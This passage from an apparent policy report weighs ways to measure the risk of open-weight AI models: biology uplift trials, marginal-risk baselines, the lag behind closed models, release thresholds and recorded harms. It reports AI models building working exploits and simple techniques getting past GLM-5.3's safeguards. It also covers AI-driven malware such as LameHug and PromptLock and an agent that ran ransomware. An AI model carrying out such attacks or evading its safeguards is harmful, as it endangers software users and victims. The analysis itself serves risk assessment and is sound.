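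Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody in it worked without a model. It could show only whether one model helped more than the other, and it was too small to do that reliably.

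### What a null result can exclude

"No significant difference" can mean that there was no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. The confidence interval distinguishes these cases. In the laboratory trial, the interval for the main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with the AI model cutting success by three quarters as with it more than doubling success.

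The same data do exclude a large absolute change. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting the models to raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, a gain of almost 22 percentage points. Given the observed rates, the largest plausible gain was about 6 points. The trial was a poor test of the ratio because few people in either group finished. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

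The table uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions to calculate how many people a better trial would need. It starts from the 6.6% success rate in the internet group and assumes an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Success triples | 19.8% | 80 |
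| Success doubles | 13.2% | 250 |
| 1.42 times as many succeed | 9.4% | 1,200 |
| 1.05 times as many succeed | 6.9% | 72,000 |

Reflection AI's trial rules out much less, because with one success among ten people, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from almost zero to about 45%.

All of these newer trials recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about other attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that an organised group can pool its members' skills and act on better information, and that insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States may gain less in relative terms because they start with more expertise, although a small gain may matter more when a state makes it.

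A null result also applies only to the models tested, at the time of the test. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using theirs to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and users' skill with them would improve. Their result partly carries over to open-weight models, because the closed models they tested had no safety classifiers. The trial gives a rough idea of how much an open-weight model with abilities similar to those mid-2025 models would help a novice in the laboratory.

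### Comparing each release with the last

Any measurement of marginal risk needs a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

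The choice of baseline matters because small increases compound. Suppose each release raises the risk by 5% over the level after the previous release. After n releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level. After ten, it is 63% higher, although comparing each model with the last would show only a 5% increase each time. Under that comparison, a rule against releases that add more than 10% would allow all ten. If the baseline were fixed at the starting level, the same rule would block the second release, which brings the total increase to 10.25%.

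No practical trial could detect these steps, because detecting a 5% relative increase in a 6.6% success rate takes 72,000 people in each group. A developer that runs an ordinary trial at every release would get a null result every time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this gradual process "risk creep".

The calculation assumes that each model adds to the risk from all the earlier ones. Ten models with the same abilities would not raise the risk by 63%, because an attacker who has one gains little from the other nine. Better defences could also offset some of the increase.

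Recent releases show how the baseline changes as new models become part of it. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models before publishing it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that outside testers of the company's Inkling models found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond "existing open-weight models". Reflection AI then compared Beam with 12 open models, including gpt-oss and Inkling. Each developer may have been right about its own model, but none of these comparisons measures how much risk the releases have added in total.

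Beam's biology results can look more or less worrying depending on the baseline. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of the 13 models. All 13 scored above 48%, and a score of 31% beats the typical expert biologist tested on questions from their own field. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which it defines as no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Someone who compared the same scores with the technology of 2023 would probably be more concerned about all 13 models.

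### When the baseline is a closed model

The marginal risk of an open-weight model can change after its release, even if the model is no more capable than a closed one that people can already use. The comparison changes whenever the closed model's provider tightens its controls or withdraws the model.

Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can produce a workable plan without AI, and 30% can do so with either a closed model or a new open-weight one. On the day the open-weight model is released, its marginal risk is zero. A year later, the closed model's provider introduces better filters, and only 12% of attackers succeed with it. The open-weight model now adds 18 percentage points, although its weights have not changed. If the provider withdraws the closed model, the open-weight model adds 20 points.

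An open-weight model should therefore be compared with the closed model as its provider offers it, including its safeguards, and the comparison should allow for the provider's ability to improve them. However, Kapoor and colleagues reasonably warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people regularly get around their safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this, as 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting information from the models that could be used for harm. But these participants were solving set problems, and a provider might have noticed someone who spent weeks asking how to carry out an attack.

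### Clauses about rivals' releases

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies took rivals' models into account in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition is easy to meet when the rival's model has open weights, because almost any working filter is stronger than refusals that users can remove.

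Meta's framework reserves its highest risk level for a model without which a particular catastrophe "would not occur". If two developers release equally dangerous models, neither meets this definition, because the catastrophe could still happen with the other one. Williams and colleagues compare the general problem to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its dust made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

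Anthropic has changed its approach for a related reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in early versions of its policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. It dropped that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy still uses a fixed baseline in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where the baseline is what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

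Williams and colleagues accept that extra precautions can seem pointless when an equally capable model has none. But they argue that matching a rival's weaker precautions leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Even then, the risk of accidents rises, because every additional user of a poorly protected model is another person it could harm. Williams and colleagues expect standards to fall either suddenly, when one developer's decision frees all the others to lower theirs, or through many small steps whose combined effect nobody tracks.

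Their practical objection, that a company can rarely check a rival's capabilities and safeguards, is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. But this also makes open-weight models the easiest for a company to cite as a reason to relax its own safeguards. An open release can therefore increase risk by leading companies to loosen the safeguards on closed models, and an uplift trial of the open model would not detect that.

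### Whether to use a baseline at all

Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse for continuing to build dangerous systems. It compares AI developers to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month, which would hardly be acceptable just because other laboratories were careless too. A comment on the post gives the example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³) with all three developers and 96% (1 − 0.2²) with only two, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

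Defenders of marginal risk answer that if we ignored the baseline, we would also have to condemn search engines and textbooks, which help some attackers too. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about a language model that repeats biology from Wikipedia. Withholding such a model would deprive legitimate users of it and barely hinder an attacker. Absolute risk is also very hard to estimate, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Comparing two models is easier because researchers can give both the same test.

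This argument is convincing as a case for having a baseline, but not for moving it with every release. Search engines and textbooks were available in 2023, so a model that only repeats them adds no risk over a fixed 2023 baseline either. European transport regulators do use a moving baseline, but it moves towards greater safety. They require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so a competitor's poor safety record does not loosen the requirement.

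A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. By late 2026 many ordinary models exceed what was possible in 2023, so withholding one more would achieve little. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed standards could handicap a developer whose rivals take fewer precautions. Developers could report both comparisons, since they inform different decisions. The comparison with current models indicates what withholding one release would prevent. Governments planning defences or writing rules for every developer need the comparison with 2023, because it indicates how much the risk has grown across all releases.

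### Marginal risk on the five criteria

| Criterion | Compared with a fixed past baseline | Compared with the latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Fair: asks what AI has added, but trials cover only some steps towards harm | Fair for the effect of one release, poor for the total |
| Robust | Fair: written, computer and laboratory tasks give different answers | Poor: depends on which rivals the developer picks and how well it tests them |
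| Durable | Fair: the comparison stays the same, but defences and users' skills change | Poor: every new release moves the baseline |
| Measurable for a model nobody hosts | Good: a trial needs only the weights and volunteers | Good against open rivals, fair against closed ones |
| Available before release | Fair: quick for written plans, slow for laboratory work | Fair, for the same reason |

Marginal risk is closer than compute, test scores or tamper resistance to what people need to know when deciding whether to release a model, but measuring it takes time and money. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and few developers would delay every release that long. Such trials may be more useful for checking the cheaper tests. If researchers gave novices models of different strengths and measured how much each model helped them in the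 laboratory, they could learn what score on a written virology test corresponds to a real improvement in laboratory work. Developers could then compare later models against that score within days, at least until people learned to use the models better.

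## Closed models as an early warning, and thresholds for open ones

An uplift trial or a fine-tuning study can begin only after the model exists. A government that wants to prepare earlier can look at closed models, because open-weight models have so far tended to catch up with them within about a year.

### The policymaking runway

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model reaching the same one, also known as the capability lag. Because nobody can recall released weights, the agency thought restrictions would work best before the open-weight model came out. It wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models that were ahead of the open ones, and to require those audits where it had the authority.

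A lag of six months gives less than six months to prepare. Somebody has to confirm that the closed model really has the ability, and the government then has to choose a response and carry it out:

warning time = lag − time to confirm − time to decide and act

NTIA's report came nine months after the executive order that requested it. With a six-month lag, a government that needed one month to confirm an ability and nine to respond would be four months late. If it had agreed on a response beforehand and needed only a month to put it into effect, it would have four months to spare.

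### Measuring the lag

The simplest method is to take an open-weight model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first scored as high. Single tests are noisy and soon become too easy, so most researchers combine many.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the US Commerce Department, does this with item response theory. Psychologists developed the method to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. CAISI treats models as the students and gives each one an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model completes a task is then

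p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of completing a given task. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. The closed model most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at eight months.

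Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on its combined index, and averages the lag over several months of releases. AISI looks for the closed model whose success rate is closest to the open model's, using 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks.

In 2024 and 2025, estimates of how far open-weight models trailed the frontier commonly ran from six months to a year, although Epoch AI's estimate was only three months by October 2025. In security, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two released in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, released in June, with two earlier ones: overall with GPT-5.2, from December, and in security with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months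 behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's method to the newer GLM-5.3. The latest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
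| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 in security |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, security | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, security | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag between open and closed models can depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for the same model, using tests it had committed to before seeing the results, two of which had problems that were not public. V4 Pro scored 97% to Opus 4.6's 92% on one set of competition mathematics, but trailed it 44% to 60% on a private programming test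 and 46% to 63% on abstract puzzles. An average weighted towards this kind of mathematics would therefore give a short lag. *How far behind are open models?* also found that open models lagged further on private tests than on public ones, and the smallest gap it found was around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

The lag also varies with the subject and the length of the task. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in security than overall. Within security, AISI found the model four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. AISI considered the second figure weaker evidence because it was based on fewer simulations. Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

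A gap in points does not correspond to a fixed number of months, because the frontier advances in jumps. The 8-point gap that Epoch AI reported in May is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models around eight months apart, yet the average lag was four months.

For early warning, the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters less than the shortest lag. If one open-weight model is 93 days behind and another is 177, the warning lasts 93 days.

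### Exploit-building in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen public benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in building exploits. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first.

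If open-weight models lag by 3 to 12 months, one would reach the same ability between July 2026 and April 2027. With AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, it would happen between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight models would repeat a jump this large.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched some of the closed models' cyber capabilities in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before the planned deadline for releasing the weights. In one of ten attempts, the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. But on 41 exploit-building tasks, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

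GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it too was strong at building complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but independent researchers support their main point. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks by itself for roughly $1,000 of computing each, and that a victim only had to load a web page for the attacks to work.

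Whether open-weight models had caught up by autumn depends on how we define the ability:

| What counts as catching up | First open-weight model | Time after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3 | 3 to 4 months |
| Building working exploits for real software unaided | GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months |
| Matching its score on Epoch AI's cyber index | None by mid-October | More than 6 months |

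Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on that index and Mythos Preview scored 165, though some scores came from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 was far from reliable at longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an openly available model.

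Lag estimates published before GLM-5.3 came out correctly implied that open-weight models would be building serious exploits by late 2026. Some defenders also used the lag to look for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues credit the restricted release of Mythos Preview with helping them find more than 10,000 in critical software. The model's developer chose to restrict the release, and no government threshold prompted that decision.

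### Where the lag misleads

Benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in practice. Open-weight models do relatively well on short, well-known tests and worse on unfamiliar work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks. It takes longer still for ordinary people to be able to run models of similar ability at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

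The lag can also understate or overstate an attacker's wait, because price and access matter as well as ability. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and DeepSeek's did worse on this attack than a seven-month-old closed model that was not itself at the frontier. But on tasks that both Opus and DeepSeek's model can do, the cheaper model may be more useful to a criminal than its score suggests.

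CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the general public never gets a version without those safeguards. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-building tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. An open release may therefore give many attackers their first real chance to use an ability, even if a closed model has had it for months.

Developers of open-weight models can shorten their lag behind closed models by distilling them. They may also close the gap with little warning by training a model for one dangerous skill. Z.ai did something close to this when it trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments.

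The real lag between closed and open-weight models may exceed four months because closed laboratories have stronger models they have not published, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of Epoch AI's May analysis. The extra time doesn't help anyone outside the laboratory. If a company builds a model in January and announces it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, the lag is seven months but the public has had four months' warning. Governments would gain the other three only by testing closed models before release.

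The indicator gives no warning if an open-weight model reaches a capability before closed models do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both at building exploits, so it did not lead in security generally. Specialised models are a more serious gap in the indicator. No closed chatbot had the same ability before Evo, the open-weight DNA model, so a government watching only the leading closed language models could have missed it.

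Even an accurate lag only shows when open-weight models will gain an ability, and doesn't measure how dangerous that ability is. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The institute concluded that the gap had broadly held while the ability available to everybody had risen. Somebody tracking only the lag would have missed that open-weight models had become much better at hacking.

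### NTIA's portfolio of risks

A government needs thresholds as well as dates to decide what should happen when models gain an ability. NTIA recommended keeping a portfolio of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of policy responses prepared in advance. If an indicator reached its threshold, the government would consider using one of those responses.

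Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how widely people had adopted a system or how easily they could buy materials needed for a weapon. Officials would also track benefits where relevant. The agency also wanted them to consider whether they could address a risk better downstream, for example by restricting dangerous materials instead of model weights.

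An entry for the 2026 example might have looked like this, with invented details:

| Part of the entry | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals use an open-weight model to attack widely used software |
| Leading indicator | Share of 41 known browser flaws for which the best closed model can run its own code |
| Threshold | 25%, or about 10 of the 41 |
| Prepared responses | Ship security fixes faster, give defenders early access to the model, test the next open-weight models before release |

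The strongest closed models scored 20 of 41 in July 2026, well past this threshold, while Kimi K3 scored zero. An official following the entry would have started work before any open-weight model had the same ability. The plan would have depended much less on guessing the lag correctly, because the closed models' ability was the trigger and the responses were ready.

The difficulty is choosing the numbers. A threshold of 60% on the same test would not have triggered anything by July, and nothing in the test shows which figure is right. Connecting a score with damage would take trials or records of real attacks. Somebody would also have to replace the test whenever models mastered it, without using the replacements to quietly raise the threshold.

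NTIA acknowledged that restrictions on weights work only as far as other countries agree to them. An American rule would not by itself have stopped Z.ai, a Beijing company, from publishing GLM-5.3, but faster security updates help no matter who releases the model. NTIA held that limits on access should require significant evidence of risk, which suggests a lower threshold for responses that cost little and do no harm if the alarm is false.

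### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

The most detailed attempt to write thresholds for open weights comes partly from the company that made GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues start from red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early-warning signs. They then judge how close a release comes to these lines on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where and under what rules people will run the model. For open weights, this could be almost anywhere.
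- Threat source: who or what might cause harm, from a lone user of a ready-made tool to an organisation with a developer's resources, and including accidents.
- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced person could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, not what the released version does.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. Open models can add to this by helping defenders.

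A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. This comparison places a model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release a green model with ordinary documentation and monitoring, provided that modified versions of it would also be acceptable. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow model and suspends the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after release, only defences elsewhere can still limit the harm.

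The more risk a closed provider's filters and account checks remove, the stricter the thresholds for open weights should be. Suppose a provider blocks 90% of harmful attempts and one in ten of the rest succeeds, so that 1% succeed overall. An open-weight model with nothing to block attempts would be equally safe only if at most 1% of them succeeded, a tenth of the closed model's rate for unblocked attempts. If the provider blocked just 20%, the limit for the open model would be 8%, close to the closed model's 10%. The case for stricter thresholds is therefore weaker if the safeguards on closed models are poor, and Tse and colleagues concede that people have misused those models too. They would also let thresholds for open models rise again if open communities became good at finding and countering threats.

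The framework also uses the capability lag to decide how much testing a release needs. Testing is most intensive when the release exceeds the closed frontier, standard when it matches it, and lighter when it is well below. This spares small developers unnecessary work, but if progress continues, a model as capable as GLM-5.3 will soon be well below the frontier and qualify for lighter testing, even though it can write exploits just as well. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up and want developers to review the trend periodically, which would help if the review compared models against a fixed level of ability.

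### Whether anyone has set such thresholds

Tse and colleagues state that thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated", citing a Partnership on AI document from July 2024. That document can't establish whether anyone articulated such thresholds in the following two years.

More recent evidence points the same way. Tse and colleagues report that the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its preliminary report of July 2026, argued that shared and standardised risk thresholds are urgently needed. This implies that no set had been agreed worldwide, but the panel was referring to AI thresholds in general, so a single developer or government could still have written one for its own open releases.

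The framework calls for lower thresholds for open weights but doesn't specify how much lower. It cites GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release, because security partners evaluated the model before the weights came out, but doesn't assign it to a zone. Fasano and colleagues looked at the same release and concluded that its lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do. A numerical threshold would have given both sides something to check the release against.

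### Is a holistic judgement a metric?

Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement over the four dimensions and explicitly reject a separate test for each. This judgement is not a metric in the sense of a measurable quantity. It has no units and no rule for combining the dimensions, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

Small disagreements between assessors can grow quickly when their ratings are combined. Suppose assessors rate the first three dimensions from 1 to 5, multiply the ratings, and call a release unacceptable above 40. An assessor who gives three 3s gets 27 and approves the release. Another who rates each dimension just one point higher gets 64 and rejects it. The framework doesn't prescribe a formula like this, but without one the same sensitivity remains and is harder to see.

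All four dimensions are still worth including, because the same exploit-writing ability is less dangerous where people install security updates within hours than where they wait for months, and no test of the weights can detect that difference. But Tse and colleagues tie the resilience dimension to "the receiving society", which is a problem because open weights reach every society on the day of release. A model whose harms one country can manage may overwhelm another.

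Assessors could make the judgement more like a measurement by publishing a rating and the evidence for each dimension, then giving the same file to several independent panels. Outsiders would have some reason to trust the zone if the panels usually agreed on it, but otherwise it would depend mainly on who was on the panel.

| Criterion | Capability lag | NTIA's portfolio | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
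| Valid | Fair for timing, poor for harm | Depends on the indicators chosen | Fair: includes attackers and defences, but nobody has compared it with outcomes |
| Robust | Poor: two or eight months for the same model | Fair if officials fix tests and thresholds in advance | Poor: no units or rule for combining the parts |
| Durable | Fair: mostly 3 to 10 months since 2025, but useless where open models lead | Fair if somebody keeps the tests current | Fair: assessors can allow for new defences |
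| Measurable for a model nobody hosts | Good | Good for ability, poor for actual use | Fair: the users and settings are hard to observe |
| Available before release | Good: gives notice before the open model exists | Good where closed models lead | Good, but later evidence may change the zone |

One advantage of the portfolio over measures based only on testing models is that its social indicators can include what people have actually done with the models. An official could compare counts of fraud cases or successful intrusions with test scores and adjust a threshold when the two diverged. This requires a reliable count of harms and a way to tell which involved an open-weight model.

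## Recorded harms from open-weight models and how they are counted

A government can check its thresholds against real events only if somebody records those events and finds out which models people used. For open-weight models, the record so far includes thousands of confirmed images of child sexual abuse and tens of thousands of models made to imitate real people, but only a few cyberattacks. Nobody has publicly traced a biological or chemical attack to an open-weight model.

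### Sexual abuse imagery of children

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to view child sexual abuse material. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts judged in 2025 to show realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and 65% of them fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

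How fast the problem is growing depends on what one counts. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, and subtracting the known figures from that total gives the missing ones.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
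| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | Up 15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | Down 34% |

Campaigners and sceptics could both truthfully cite this table, using the first and last rows respectively. The average report contained 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the amount of material. The foundation cautions that its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public sends in. AI-generated material is still a small part of its work. According to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), the foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds that year, and the 491 AI-related reports were about 0.16% of them.

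Published totals of AI-generated child sexual abuse material do not separate what was made with open models from what was made with closed ones. Evidence about which models offenders use comes mainly from analysts who read their forums. The Internet Watch Foundation concludes that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice". Some forums ban members who try to make this material with cloud services, because the operators could identify them. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. The foundation's analysts saw offenders adopt new open video models as soon as developers released them in 2025, which may explain part of the jump in abuse videos.

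Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material are stronger evidence of harm than any test score, because the model's output is itself illegal and often depicts a real child. By contrast, a model that answers virology questions contributes to an outbreak only if many further steps succeed. The totals are probably too low, since offenders keep much of the material on private devices or exchange it over encrypted networks that the foundation cannot see.

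### Deepfakes of real people

For deepfakes more generally (realistic fake images of identifiable people), the best figures count the tools instead of the images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a website for sharing image models, for model variants that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, nearly all of which were made to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. At least one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

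The study does not show how many of these models people used for sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so makers had a reason to omit such tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Their figures are good evidence that the tools were easy to get, and are consistent with what Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024, that open models had added considerably to this harm.

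Surveys can reach victims who never report anything. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. But a victim usually can't tell which model somebody used to make an image, or even whether they used AI. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives figures from Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down. Children reported 420 images they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

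Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, citing payment processors and new legislation, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. Users had already saved copies, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to reupload them, which put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

### Cybercrime

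Investigators have named open-weight models in only a few real attacks. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program, LameHug, that got its commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The attackers used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face instead of running it on their own machines. Hugging Face could have cut them off, so the misuse did not depend on having the weights. Google later reported seeing several AI-powered programs in real attacks, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

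In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with modest skills had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries. The security blog Cyber and Ramen examined a server that the attacker had left exposed and found that it used both DeepSeek, whose weights are public, and Anthropic's closed model Claude. A count of attacks involving open-weight models might include this one, but it is unclear whether the attacker would have done any worse with Claude alone.

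In other cases the model remains unknown. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) summarises a July attack in which an AI agent encrypted a victim's AI models and training data, but it does not name the model behind the agent.

Criminals can also buy or download models made for criminal use. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. The existence of these models shows that somebody expects demand for them, but not how many attacks people have carried out with them.

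These few cases do not reflect what the newest models can do. The first open-weight model to build working exploits unaided, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out only in August 2026, and an intrusion can take months to detect.

### Biological and chemical attacks

The evidence about open-weight models and biological or chemical weapons consists of test scores, trials with volunteers and experiments on removing safeguards. As far as is publicly known, no investigator has shown that anyone used such a model to prepare or carry out an attack. Police and intelligence agencies may know of attempts that they have not disclosed. How much the lack of confirmed cases shows about the risk also depends on how many people have tried.

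The nearest cases on record involve explosives and closed models. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him warnings and information already available on the internet. Even though the model and its answers were known, people could still disagree about whether it had made any difference.

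### PromptLock, an attack that never happened

On 26 August 2025, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET found a program that the company announced later that day as the first known AI-powered ransomware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flagged AI-Powered Ransomware Was NYU's Work* (2025). Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and reported that it used gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. That model was the smaller of the two that OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. ESET said it had seen no actual attacks and thought the program was a proof of concept or unfinished.

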